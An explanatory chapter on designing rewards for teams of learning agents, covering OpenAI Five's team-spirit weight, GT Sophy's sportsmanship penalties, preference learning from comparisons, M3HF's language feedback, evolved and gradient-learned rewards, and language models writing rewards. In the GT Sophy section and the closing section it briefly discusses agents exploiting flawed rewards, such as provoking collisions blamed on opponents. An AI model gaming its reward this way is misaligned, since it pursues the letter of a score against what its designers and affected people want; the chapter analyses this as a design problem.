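People often recognise the behaviour they want before they can write a formula for it. A racing driver, for instance, may be sure that an overtaking move was unfair without being able to define fairness. Advocates of adjusting agents by watching them conclude that people should judge the agents' behaviour and leave the details to learning. In an early but untested example, Humphrys proposed raising or lowering an agent's strength until the robot's behaviour looked right.

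Most reward design already works a little like this. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) describes it as a loop in which designers evaluate a reward function and improve it until they find it acceptable. The person in the loop can change the weights in a hand-written formula or choose between finished systems. A more formal option is for the person to compare recordings of the agents and let a program infer a reward from those comparisons.

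### Sharing rewards in OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2 in 2019, is a team of five agents that each control one character, called a hero. A game can last tens of thousands of time steps, so in addition to winning, OpenAI rewarded events that human players generally consider good.

Berner and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list the reward amounts. A win gives every hero 5, a hero that dies loses 1, and each unit of gold gives 0.006 to the hero that gains it. Killing an enemy hero carries a penalty of 0.6 because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, and the designers wanted to reduce the total reward. They also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes of play. Heroes grow much stronger during a game, so late rewards would otherwise have outweighed early ones.

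A weight called team spirit, $\tau$, sets how much the heroes share. If $\rho_i$ is the reward that hero $i$ earned and $\bar\rho$ is the average over the five heroes, hero $i$ learns from

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho.$$

Suppose one hero earns 10 and the others earn nothing:

| Team spirit | Reward to the hero that earned 10 | Reward to each teammate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 7.6 | 0.6 |
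| 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

The total is always 10. This is the same mixture as the apple-pickers' reward exchange, in different notation. A team spirit of 0.3 means that each hero keeps 76% of its own reward.

OpenAI wanted the whole team to succeed, which corresponds to a team spirit of 1. But a fully shared reward is a noisy signal, so the designers started team spirit at 0.3 and raised it to 1 during training. In a second training run, called Rerun, they kept it at 0.3 for 13 days and then raised it to 0.8 over a day or two. They stopped Rerun before the planned increase to 1, when it was winning more than 98% of its games against the original OpenAI Five.

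The designers timed changes like these by watching for plateaus in the agents' skill rating. Testing each change in a separate run was impractical, and they don't claim that their settings were the best. A comparison of different weights early in training does support a low starting value. Agents with a team spirit of 0 improved fastest at first, but those with 0.5 soon overtook them. Berner and colleagues expected a value of 1 to be best late in training, but didn't test it.

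Another adjustment mattered less than its designers had thought. At one stage they noticed that all five heroes stayed together in one of the map's three lanes and fought whoever came along. This brought quick rewards but gave up the resources in the other lanes. The designers began assigning heroes to lanes at random, with a penalty of 0.15 for every second a hero spent in the wrong one. When they later compared training with and without lane assignments, the difference was small, so the agents might have learned to spread out anyway.

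A small experiment raises the same doubt about the other hand-written rewards. Agents that learned only from winning and losing reached a skill rating of 155, well above the 100 of a hand-coded program. A gap of about 8 points means that the stronger side wins 80% of games. However, these agents needed far more training to get there than agents that also received the hand-written rewards.

### Fair play on a racetrack

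In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) had a goal that nobody had defined exactly. Their agent, GT Sophy, races cars in a PlayStation game. Each car learns from its own reward, a sum whose weights the developers tuned by hand.

The main reward term is the distance the car has advanced along the track, and other terms penalize leaving the track, hitting a wall and skidding. With these terms alone, a car could get a high reward by following a fast opponent and had no reason to risk a collision by passing. The developers therefore added a bonus for gaining ground on a nearby opponent and an equal penalty for losing it. Because the two cancel, a car can't accumulate reward by passing the same opponent repeatedly.

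Sportsmanship was harder to reward. When cars touch, human stewards decide whether to punish a driver. The rules are ambiguous and the decision depends on context, such as what the contact did to the other car, but the game reports only that contact occurred. The developers tried several formulas for assigning blame in each collision, but as the formulas modelled blame more closely, the stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive.

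Wurman and colleagues don't explain why. One possibility is that an agent that is penalized only for collisions it causes can learn to provoke collisions that the formula attributes to the opponent, for example by braking hard in front of another car.

For the final races, the developers penalised every collision, whoever was at fault, and added an extra penalty for hitting a car from behind. On the fastest track, raising the general penalty made the cars timid, so the developers added a separate penalty for contact that was probably unsporting, such as sideswiping an opponent on a straight.

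The stewards and drivers objected to behaviour but didn't write rewards themselves, so the developers had to guess which change to the formula would fix it. Each guess was slow to test, because training a policy to race in traffic took 7 to 12 days. Humphrys's robot could respond to a new strength much faster, since its agents didn't have to relearn their Q-values.

Four GT Sophy cars lost to four of the world's best players by 86 points to 70 in July 2021, and won the rematch in October by 104 to 52. The developers had changed the training, the network, the rewards and the practice opponents in between, so the improvement can't be credited to the rewards alone. In the last race of the rematch, GT Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact and the human team received one. That is a reasonable result given that nobody could write down a rule for what counts as excessive contact, but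 only three races counted towards the score.

### Choosing among finished systems

The developers also used human judgement after training. GT Sophy's skills kept fluctuating even after its overall performance stopped improving, so a later version might be slightly better at passing and slightly worse in a difficult corner. The developers saved versions at regular intervals, raced them against other AI agents and discarded the weaker ones. A committee then reviewed scores, plots and videos of the rest. The most promising versions raced each other in a tournament, and the finalists raced test drivers, whose impressions counted towards the final choice.

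Choosing this way doesn't require anyone to decide in advance how many seconds a collision is worth, but the committee could choose only from the differences that happened to arise during training. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the objectives separate and deliberately trains policies with different trade-offs between them, so a person can choose after seeing the results.

Suppose a program has trained five policies for a team of warehouse robots:

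| Policy | Parcels delivered per hour | Battery charge left after a shift |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10% |
| B | 50 | 40% |
| C | 45 | 35% |
| D | 36 | 45% |
| E | 30 | 55% |

B is better than C on both results, so nobody who cares only about these two should choose C. The other four policies form the Pareto set, which contains every policy for which no available alternative is at least as good on all objectives and better on at least one.

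A person who sees this table can choose a policy that adjusting weights would never find. A manager who needs at least 35 parcels an hour and at least 45% charge has to choose D. Now suppose the manager had instead given each parcel a weight of $w_1$ and each percentage point of charge a weight of $w_2$. For D to score higher than B, the weights must satisfy

$$36w_1 + 45w_2 > 50w_1 + 40w_2, \quad\text{so}\quad w_2 > 2.8\,w_1.$$

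For D to score higher than E, they must satisfy

$$36w_1 + 45w_2 > 30w_1 + 55w_2, \quad\text{so}\quad w_2 < 0.6\,w_1.$$

No positive weights satisfy both conditions, so the manager can never get D by adjusting them. For the same reason, a program that trains one policy for each of many weightings will leave D out of the table. The search for policies therefore has to allow for more than weighted sums.

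A system with several agents may also have several people choosing between trade-offs. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, argue that designers should judge trade-offs by their value to the system's users. Users can disagree even when all the agents receive the same rewards. A manager who wants fast deliveries and one who wants charged batteries will prefer different rows of the table, so they need a vote or some other rule to choose one.

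If each user chooses a policy for their own robot, the table becomes unreliable, because each robot's results depend on the others. Suppose a fast robot delivers 60 parcels an hour among cautious robots but only 35 among other fast ones, which get in its way. Every user might choose the fast policy expecting 60 parcels an hour and get 35. To predict what users will get, a designer has to find an equilibrium of their choices.

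### Learning a reward from comparisons

A person can also judge behaviour piece by piece while a program works out the reward. The usual method shows an observer two recordings and asks which is better. It then looks for a reward function that explains the answers. Most versions use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If $R(\sigma)$ is the total reward in recording $\sigma$, the probability that the observer prefers $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_2$ is

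$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma_1)}}{e^{R(\sigma_1)} + e^{R(\sigma_2)}}.$$

If the reward function gives two recordings totals of 3 and 2, the program predicts a 73% chance that the observer will prefer the first. The prediction is the same for totals of 13 and 12, because only the difference matters. The program adjusts its reward function to make the observer's actual answers as probable as possible.

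The scale of the fitted reward depends on how consistent the observer is. Suppose one observer prefers the better of two recordings of robot A 73% of the time, and another prefers the better of two recordings of robot B 95% of the time. The fitted reward gap between the recordings is about 1 for A and 2.9 for B. If a designer then adds the two rewards, B has nearly three times as much influence as A. Nobody chose that weighting, and it may exist only because B's observer paid closer attention.

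### Which agent was responsible?

Judging a group is harder than judging one agent because the observer has to decide which agent caused what happened. If three robot cooks deliver a salad late, an observer may blame the one standing idle beside a chopping board, when the real cause is another cook that left a tomato on it. When several agents control one robot, the observer sees only the robot's action and must guess which agent had control. Timing adds to the difficulty. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi point out that people always respond some time after the action, and that the response may be about one moment or a whole sequence.

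The observer could avoid the question by judging only the group as a whole, but that takes many comparisons. Bagnell and Ng's counting argument about global rewards, in which each of $n$ agents has one right action out of two, also works for comparisons. A comparison has only two possible answers, so $2^m$ takes the place of $(n+1)^m$ in their bound. The learner can't reliably get 90% of the agents right unless

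$$m \ge \frac{0.32\,n + \ln(1/4)}{\ln 2}.$$

For 100 agents, that means at least 45 comparisons, and the number grows roughly in proportion to the size of the group.

If the observer judges each agent separately, one pair of recordings is enough. Every agent takes one action in the first recording and the other in the second. But the observer then has to make 100 judgements about that pair, so this doesn't save much work.

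### What the recordings have to show

*Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies the version with a separate answer for each agent. Each answer depends on that agent's own total reward, so the same recording can be good for one agent and bad for another. The learner has to find a Nash equilibrium from a fixed collection of recordings and answers.

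With one agent, it is enough for the collection to cover the best policy. With several, covering an equilibrium is not enough. The two robots that could help each other or work alone show why. Suppose the collection contains only recordings in which both robots help, where each gets 3, and recordings in which both work alone, where each gets 1. The answers favour mutual help for both robots. They would be equally likely in either of these situations:

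- When only one robot helps, it gets 0 and the other gets 4, as before, so each robot does better by working alone.
- When only one robot helps, both get 2. Each robot does better by helping, whatever the other does.

In one situation, the only equilibrium is for both robots to work alone, and in the other it is for both to help. The collection covers both outcomes, but no learner could tell from it which situation the robots are in. The learner would need recordings in which one robot helps and the other doesn't.

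Zhang and colleagues prove that such recordings are enough in general, under a standard assumption that rewards and state changes are linear in known features. The recordings have to cover an equilibrium and every policy that a single agent could switch to while the others keep theirs, but not every combination of policies. In practice, observers need to see both a well-coordinated team and what happens when one member behaves differently.

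Even a perfect collection of answers may not lead to the behaviour that observers prefer. The method learns each robot's reward and then predicts a stable outcome. When the lone worker gets 4, the method correctly predicts that both robots will work alone, although every answer in the original collection favoured mutual help. A designer who wants the robots to cooperate still has to combine their rewards.

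*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) studies the same problem when some of the data is corrupted. The paper explains that the learner estimates rewards from the differences between paired recordings, so the recordings in a pair have to differ in the features that matter. If both recordings in every pair contain the same number of collisions, for example, the answers give no information about how bad a collision is.

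Comparisons also don't determine when a reward arose, because the formula uses only the total. When Zhang and colleagues fitted rewards in the usual way, the predictions were mostly near zero with occasional spikes, which made them hard to learn from. They penalised large differences between predicted rewards at neighbouring time steps to spread the reward out. This makes learning easier but assumes that reward changes gradually, which would be wrong for a sudden event such as a crash.

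### Comparisons without human observers

Fitting a reward and then training agents on it gives errors two chances to enter. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, skip the separate reward and learn Q-values directly from comparisons of whole teams. This is possible because Q-values already determine a reward. The reward for a step is the Q-value of the team's joint action minus the discounted value of the state that follows:

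$$r(s,a) = Q_{\text{tot}}(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_{\text{tot}}(s')\big].$$

O-MAPL puts the right-hand side into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the Q-values until they fit the answers. It calculates $Q_{\text{tot}}$ as a weighted sum of the agents' values, with learned weights that can change with the situation. The observer therefore judges only the team, and the program has to infer each agent's contribution to the result.

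Bui and colleagues tested O-MAPL on StarCraft battles and simulated robots. They found no multi-agent comparisons labelled by people, so they generated labels in two ways. In the first, they marked the recording from a collection of better play as preferred. In the second, they gave GPT-4o, a language model, details such as the units' health and positions and asked it to choose between the recordings. The table shows win rates averaged over the 19 StarCraft tasks, each with 2,000 pairs of recordings.

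| Method | Labels from quality of play | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the preferred recordings | 25.8% | 29.9% |
| Fit a reward, then train on it | 24.4% | 29.5% |
| Learn Q-values, all agents weighted equally | 32.5% | 35.6% |
| O-MAPL | 35.1% | 38.5% |

Fitting a reward first did no better than imitation. Most of O-MAPL's advantage came from learning Q-values directly, and its learned weights added less than 3 percentage points. With every method, GPT-4o's labels led to better results than the simple rule's.

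These results are good evidence for the learning method but weak evidence about human judgement. StarCraft battles have an obvious score, and labels that reflect quality of play supply that score indirectly, so nobody had to convey a preference that they couldn't put into a formula. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who did collect feedback from people for *M3HF*, say that the comparisons in Zhang and colleagues' experiments also came from simulated policies.

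### Comments on a team's play

M3HF lets a person comment in ordinary language, so they can name the agent they mean and describe the problem. The main test is a version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which three agents with separate bodies have to chop vegetables, combine them on a plate and deliver a salad. Each sees only the area around it. Training pauses at most five times for feedback, and each round works like this:

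1. The agents train for 5,000 games and then produce a video of their play.
2. A person watches the video and writes a comment.
3. GPT-4o decides which agent each part of the comment is about, or whether it applies to all of them.
4. GPT-4o turns each part into a reward by filling in a template. If the comment asks the red chef to fetch the onion, for example, that chef's new reward is minus its distance from the onion.
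5. The program adds the new reward to the agent's existing ones and reduces the weights of the older ones. If the agent then does better on the game's original reward, the newest reward gains weight. Otherwise it loses weight.

Adjusting the weights matters because the templates are crude. The red chef's new reward is highest while it holds the onion, so this reward alone would give the chef no reason to put the onion down.

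Wang and colleagues compared the full method with simpler versions in a divided kitchen, where the task was to make a three-vegetable salad. The scores are averages of the game's original reward over three runs.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| One comment at the start of training | 43.1 |
| Comments turned into rewards without assigning them to agents | 45.3 |
| Comments assigned to agents, weights not adjusted for performance | 68.7 |
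| Full method | 102.7 |

The low score for a single early comment is the best evidence here for watching agents repeatedly. An observer can't correct habits that the agents haven't formed yet. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about IRAT, which uses individual rewards as a temporary guide. The designer writes those rewards before seeing how the agents behave, so they can miss problems such as several chefs crowding around the same object.

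The size of the advantage over IRAT is less certain. In that comparison, the best version of IRAT scored 94.9 by the end of training, and M3HF scored 164.8 less than halfway through. But in the table above, the full method scored 102.7 on the same task, which is close to IRAT's score. The paper doesn't explain why M3HF's two scores differ.

M3HF also did better than standard methods on most measures in a simulated five-a-side football game. The observers usually watched a 60-second clip of the opening attack and gave advice, such as that players should run into space. The paper doesn't report how many people gave feedback in either game.

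Two further tests replaced the human observers. In the first, the researchers tested poor feedback by simulating an observer who wrongly reported that the agents had made their salads and had nothing to improve. The agents did only slightly worse than agents without feedback. This is an easy test, because a comment with no instructions is less dangerous than confident but wrong instructions. In the second, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, commented on the videos. Its advice, such as a suggestion to improve coordination, was often too vague to turn into a reward and brought little benefit.

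M3HF guards against bad comments by using the original reward to check whether each one helped. This works in Overcooked, where a delivered salad is a clear success, but it works less well for wishes that the original reward doesn't measure. If a person asks the chefs to stay out of each other's way and this slows them slightly, the program will reduce the weight of that request, even if the person is pleased with the result.

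## Searching for rewards automatically

In M3HF, a person suggests each change to the agents' rewards, and a program checks whether the change helped. Advocates of reward search would let the program make the suggestions too. They see a reward as only a means to a good score. They argue that designers, who already let programs try out learning rates and network sizes, should let them try out rewards in the same way and keep whichever produces the best agents.

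### A loop around the learning

A reward search has two nested loops. In the inner loop, agents learn from a candidate reward. In the outer loop, a program scores the trained agents and uses those scores to choose the next candidate. Humphrys's genetic search for the house robot's strengths was an early example.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined the problem for a single agent, and Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents*, extended it to teams. For $n$ agents, the best set of rewards is

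$$(r_1^*, \dots, r_n^*) = \arg\max_{(r_1, \dots, r_n) \in \mathcal{R}} \mathbb{E}\big[F(h)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards that the search may try, $h$ is the history of everything that happens while the agents learn and act, and $F$ is the score. Because the history includes the agents' poor early attempts, a reward that helps them learn quickly has an advantage. The best reward also depends on the learner, so it may change if a designer gives the agents more memory or a different learning method.

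### Why not use the score as the reward?

For a learner with unlimited time, memory and foresight, no reward can work better than the score itself. Real learners have limits, which a different reward can partly make up for. Sorg, Singh and Lewis describe the designer's task in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* as choosing the goals for the agent that best serve the designer's own.

Singh and colleagues showed the difference with a simulated animal on a 6 by 6 grid. There is always food in one corner and water in another. The animal scores a point for each step on which it is not hungry, and a meal prevents hunger for only one step. Drinking earns no points, but the animal can't eat while it is thirsty. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step.

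The animal learned by Q-learning over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, each of which gave a value to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. This one produced the highest average score:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Many of these rewards did better than any reward based on the score alone, which could distinguish only hungry from not hungry. All of the better ones gave a hungry animal less reward when it was also thirsty. Under the best one, a drink immediately raises the animal's reward by 0.04. An animal given a reward only for eating gets no immediate benefit from a drink, and it learns that drinking is useful only after value estimates have spread back from the food, one location at a time.

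The size of the penalty for thirst mattered a great deal. A penalty of 0.04 worked best, and rewards that made drinking too attractive kept the animal near the water when it should have been eating. A designer could easily guess that thirst should be penalized, but probably not by how much.

In another experiment, the animal had to open boxes to get food, but the boxes contained no food for the first 10,000 steps of its life. The best of 54,000 rewards made opening boxes rewarding in itself. An animal with this reward practised on empty boxes and already knew how to open them when the food appeared, while an animal with a reward based only on the score had to start learning then.

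### Evolving rewards in capture the flag

With several agents, each needs a reward, and how well that reward works depends on what the other agents learn. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) dealt with this in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* by training 30 agents together and evolving their rewards during training. The agents, developed at Google's DeepMind laboratory, played capture the flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to carry the opposing team's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Players can also "tag" opponents to send them back to their base.

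Each agent's reward was a table of 13 weights, one for each kind of game event, such as picking up the flag or seeing a teammate capture it. The two loops ran at the same time:

1. The program picked four agents of similar skill and had them play a game on a randomly chosen map.
2. Each agent learned from the events of the game, using its own weights.
3. The program updated the agents' skill ratings according to which team won.
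4. From time to time, it compared two agents. If the ratings gave one too low a chance of beating the other, the weaker agent copied the stronger one's policy, reward weights and learning settings.
5. Each copied weight then had a 5% chance of changing by 20%. The agent played at least 1,000 games before its settings could change again.

Agents that learned only from winning and losing made no progress, although OpenAI's Dota 2 agents did learn slowly from that signal. Agents that played copies of themselves and learned from the game's ordinary points improved, but levelled off below strong human players. The full system surpassed strong human players. After practising against a pair of its agents for twelve hours, two professional game testers won only 25% of games on new maps.

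The reward was only one part of that system, which also had a network that processed events on two timescales. A test on a game without opponents helps separate the effects of these parts. None of the agents in this table had trained on that game.

| Training | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Fixed points, playing against copies of itself | 9 |
| Fixed points, population of 30 | 14 |
| Evolved rewards, population of 30 | 23 |
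| Evolved rewards, population of 30, two-timescale network | 37 |

The increase from 14 to 23 is the best measure of what evolving the rewards achieved, since nothing else changed between those two versions. But the fixed points came from the game's scoreboard and gave a value to only six of the 13 events. They left out captures by the opposing team, for example, which the evolved rewards penalised. Some of the gain may therefore come from covering more events rather than from the search, and an expert who set all 13 weights by hand might have narrowed the gap.

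The search also changed the reward weights over the course of training. Early on, the agents had a large reward for picking up the flag. Later that weight fell, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for losing a flag both doubled. OpenAI's designers made this kind of change by hand when they raised team spirit. The evolving weights also included a reward for a teammate's captures, so the search could set how much each agent was rewarded for its partner's success.

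Jaderberg and colleagues still designed much of the reward by hand. They chose the events and decided whether to reward or penalize each one. The search could change a weight only by a percentage, so it could never turn a penalty into a reward.

### Whose score should evolution use?

Teammates in capture the flag win or lose together, but in a social dilemma the outer loop can score each agent separately or score the group. The designer must therefore choose between individual and global signals again, this time for the outer loop.

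A program that searches for rewards can spread selfish ones if it scores each robot individually. In the earlier example of two robots that choose whether to help each other, working alone scores 1 more than helping, whatever the partner does. Suppose some robots in a population have a reward that makes them help, the rest have a selfish reward, and the program pairs them at random. If it copies the rewards of the highest-scoring individuals, it will spread the selfish reward. If it instead gives both robots in a pair the same reward and scores the pair, the helpful reward scores 6 and the selfish one scores 2.

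Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, ran a much larger version of this comparison. Groups of five agents played Clean Up, the river-cleaning game described earlier, and Harvest, which resembles the earlier apple-picking task. Each agent's reward was its own apples minus any penalties, plus the output of a tiny neural network. The network took in running averages of what every player had recently earned, so evolution could make the others' success raise or lower an agent's reward.

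In one version, each agent had its own reward network, and evolution favoured the networks of agents with high individual scores. When groups were formed at random, these agents did no better in Clean Up than agents without a reward network, whose group total fell to about 0. In Harvest they did only moderately better. In the other version, all five players in a game used the same reward network, and evolution favoured networks whose groups earned the most in total. Those groups did about as well as agents with a reward designed by hand to discourage inequality.

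In the successful version, the players shared a network and evolution scored them as a group, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Individual scores also worked well when the program grouped cooperative agents together, but that requires a reliable measure of who is cooperative. In every version with a reward network, the agents knew exactly what the others had earned, which is often unrealistic.

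Evolution produced different reward functions for the two games. In Clean Up, it was enough to reward agents when other agents received rewards. Harvest needed a more complex reward, which Wang and colleagues think may have helped to stop other agents from picking too many apples. In each version, the agents' policies still learned from individual rewards, and only the evolution of the reward networks used the group's total reward.

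### Following the gradient

An evolutionary search gets little information from each candidate reward, because it uses only the final score. If the agents' learning formula is available, the program can calculate how a small change in the reward would alter the agents' next update, and how that would alter the score.

Du, Han and colleagues (2019), in *LIIR*, used this idea for teams that receive only a global reward. Each agent also has an intrinsic reward, which a neural network calculates at every step and which can differ between agents. Training alternates between two updates:

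1. Each agent adjusts its policy to earn more of the team reward and its own intrinsic reward combined.
2. The program adjusts the intrinsic rewards so that the policies they produce earn more team reward.

A simplified update shows how the second step works. Suppose agent $i$ takes action $a_i$, the team reward is $R$ and the agent's intrinsic reward is $u_i$, with weight $\lambda$. Its policy parameters change from $\theta_i$ to

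$$\theta_i' = \theta_i + \alpha\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i)\, (R + \lambda u_i).$$

If $J$ is the team reward that the new policies can expect, a slightly higher intrinsic reward changes it by

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial u_i} = \alpha \lambda\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i) \cdot \nabla_{\theta_i'} J.$$

This value is positive when making the action more likely would raise the team reward. The program therefore raises the intrinsic reward for those actions and lowers it for the others.

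Du and colleagues report that the method was effective in StarCraft battles. But the program still has to estimate $\nabla_{\theta_i'} J$ from the team reward, so it has the same credit assignment problem as the agents. The calculation also measures the effect of a reward on the next update rather than on the fully trained agent. In the experiment with empty boxes, no policy could score anything for the first 10,000 steps, so the gradient would have been zero during that time and would not have led the program to reward practice. A search that compares whole lifetimes can find a reward that encourages practice.

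Experiments by Liu and colleagues show more clearly what learned individual rewards can add. Two agents share a grid where food appears in changing places and a shelter breaks with probability 0.3 at each step. The team gains 1 for each piece of food and loses reward while the shelter is broken. Each agent plans by simulating possible futures. A gradient method adjusts a single weight in each agent's reward, which sets a bonus or penalty for visiting places the agent hasn't visited recently.

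In most of the 100 runs shown, one agent ended up with a small bonus for exploring and the other with a small penalty. The explorer gathered food while the other stayed at the shelter and repaired it. At every computing time tested, the team did far better than one whose agents used the plain team reward, even though learning the rewards took time away from planning.

A single learned reward worked better than separate ones when two agents had to corner a prey, a task that didn't call for different roles. The benefit of separate rewards also depended on the agents' limits, since agents that planned far enough ahead divided up the food and shelter work at least as well with the plain team reward.

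### Agents that pay one another

Yang and colleagues' *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) applies the gradient idea without a group score. In its method, LIO, each agent can give rewards to the others. An agent works out how a reward would change the recipient's next update, and adjusts the rewards it gives to increase its own reward.

The two-robot example shows why selfish agents might give each other rewards. A robot earns 1 more by working alone than by helping, so any transfer above 1 makes helping the better choice. Suppose A offers B 1.5 of its own reward for helping. B now helps while A works alone, so A ends up with $4 - 1.5 = 2.5$ and B with 1.5, whereas each had 1 before. If B then makes A the same offer, both robots help, the transfers cancel and each keeps 3. Neither gains by withdrawing its offer, because the other robot would stop helping, leaving it with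 only the 1.5 it receives for its own help.

In the reward exchange that Willis and colleagues tested, the designer fixes the share of its reward that each agent gives away. Here the agents can find the transfers themselves, but each agent has to be able to make them and predict how the others will learn from them. This may be realistic for programs that one designer controls, but less so for agents that belong to competing companies.

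### Rewards written by language models

All these searches start from ingredients that a person chose, such as a list of game events or a bonus for exploring. A language model can propose the ingredients as well. The best-known early system was Eureka, which a team including researchers at the chip company Nvidia introduced in 2023. It used GPT-4 in the outer loop:

1. GPT-4 reads the simulator's source code and a description of the task, and writes several reward functions as computer code.
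2. The program trains a robot on each of them.
3. It scores the robots with the task's own measure of success.
4. GPT-4 reads the results, revises the best reward function, and the process repeats.

*The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) reports that Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robotics tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. This is strong evidence that a language model can write useful rewards when it can test and revise them. It doesn't show that the model's first attempt would beat an expert's. Most of this work also concerned single agents, so it left credit assignment within a team largely untested.

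Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, used language models for that problem. The model doesn't write code. It judges each agent's moves separately, and the program turns the judgements into individual rewards before the agents start training:

1. The program collects pairs of situations, one before and one after a move.
2. It describes each pair from one agent's point of view and asks the language model whether that agent's action helped the team. The model must assume that the teammates will act well, so that an agent doesn't get credit for making up for a lazy partner.
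3. The program fits a function $\sigma_i$ that gives higher values to the situations the model preferred, using the Bradley-Terry formula.
4. The agent's reward for a move is the change in that value, $\sigma_i(\text{after}) - \sigma_i(\text{before})$.

Using the change in value as the reward limits the harm from inconsistent answers. If three of the model's four answers favor the later situation, the fitted reward is $\ln(0.75/0.25)$, or about 1.1. If the answers split evenly, the reward is $\ln 1 = 0$, and the agent learns nothing from that move.

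In one test, two agents each had to press a switch to unlock a door. Agents trained using 4,400 pairs judged by GPT-4o reached the best possible result within 250,000 training steps. Agents using the team reward, hand-written individual rewards, VDN or QMIX learned more slowly. In another test, five pistons had to push a ball across a table. None of the standard methods had succeeded by the time the new method did. Lin and colleagues also tried LIIR, which hadn't reached good results by then either.

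The averages come from only three runs of each method, and the advantage is mainly speed. VDN and QMIX learned much faster after a few hundred thousand more steps. The quality of the language model mattered too. A small version of Llama 3.1 gave such unreliable judgements in the switch task that the agents learned nothing useful, and GPT-4o had some trouble with the physics of the pistons. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may not make these mistakes.

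The prompts also contained a lot of human advice. In a rescue task, one agent had to clear rubble so that another could reach the injured. The prompt specified which agent should wait and marked the rubble that blocked the only route to a victim. The language model still had to apply this advice to each situation, but a person had already worked out much of the strategy. Writing such advice is a form of reward design, although it uses sentences instead of numbers.

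### Will language models end reward engineering?

Su and colleagues argue that hand-designed numerical rewards are becoming obsolete for teams of agents. A designer would describe the goal in ordinary language, and a language model would turn it into rewards and revise them as the agents changed. They expect a single description to work for 2 agents or 20, and to be easier for non-specialists to check than a list of weights.

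Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion. Besides Eureka, they cite CARD, which checks candidate rewards against recorded behaviour to avoid a training run for each one, but they acknowledge that these advances mostly concern single agents and that direct demonstrations with several agents "remain limited". They propose five experiments to test their argument, including a comparison with expert rewards on team tasks, but report no results from them.

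Su and colleagues also cite the success of language models that learn from verifiable rewards, such as a reward for a correct answer to a mathematics problem. This example arguably counts against their case, because such training works well when a program can check the answer, so it relies on a clear score rather than on a model's interpretation of a request. They describe the link to teams of agents as a parallel, not direct evidence.

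One of their proposed experiments shows why verbal instructions may not be enough to define an objective. Partway through training, the designer tells the language model that "safety is now paramount". The experiment then measures whether the agents adapt correctly against a target of 0.3 times speed plus 0.7 times safety. Nothing in the instruction implies 0.7 rather than 0.9, so a person has to choose the number to judge the result. Su and colleagues recognise that instructions can be ambiguous. An instruction to cooperate, for instance, could mean sharing resources, staying out of each other's way or actively helping.

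The strongest argument for using language models is therefore that they are a better source of candidate rewards. They can read a simulator's code, suggest terms that a fixed list would leave out, and revise a reward after seeing what went wrong. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that they can also help divide credit within small teams. Designers still have to decide what the team should achieve.

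### What a search costs

The simplest search trains the agents from scratch for every candidate reward. Even for one animal on a grid of 36 squares, trying 3,240 rewards for just one lifetime of 75,000 steps each takes 243 million steps. At GT Sophy's training times, testing 100 rewards one after another would take roughly two to three years. Testing them in parallel would take less time but the same amount of computation.

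The number of candidates also grows quickly. With ten possible values for each of the 13 weights in capture the flag, there would be $10^{13}$ combinations for a single agent. Jaderberg and colleagues avoided separate training runs by changing the rewards while the agents learned. They acknowledge that this search is greedy, so it can discard a reward that slows an agent down at first but would have made it better later.

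Language models reduce the number of bad candidates but don't remove the need for training. Su and colleagues estimate that four of their proposed experiments would each need 500 to 1,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor, while the language model would cost less than $100 per experiment.

### The outer loop needs a score

The central objection to reward search is that someone must still decide how to score the trained agents before the program can choose between rewards. If that score is wrong, the search will find rewards that exploit it. Eureka needs a measure of success for each task. Lin and colleagues' method doesn't score trained agents, but it takes its description of the goal from an existing team reward. The program plays until the team completes the task, records which events earned or lost reward, and describes them to the language model.

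Advocates can reply that a score is often much easier to write than a reward. A reward has to guide each agent through thousands of decisions, so it needs to arrive often and reflect what that agent did, whereas a score only has to rank finished teams. The best evidence is capture the flag, where the agents learned nothing when winning or losing was their only reward, but the same signal was good enough to choose between rewards.

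The reply works when people can state success briefly and completely, as with winning a game or passing a test that covers everything they want. It doesn't help much with the house robot, because scoring it means comparing fires with dirt and strangers, which takes the same judgements as writing a global reward. It doesn't help with sportsmanship on a racetrack either, because "win the race" leaves it out and the stewards found it hard to define.

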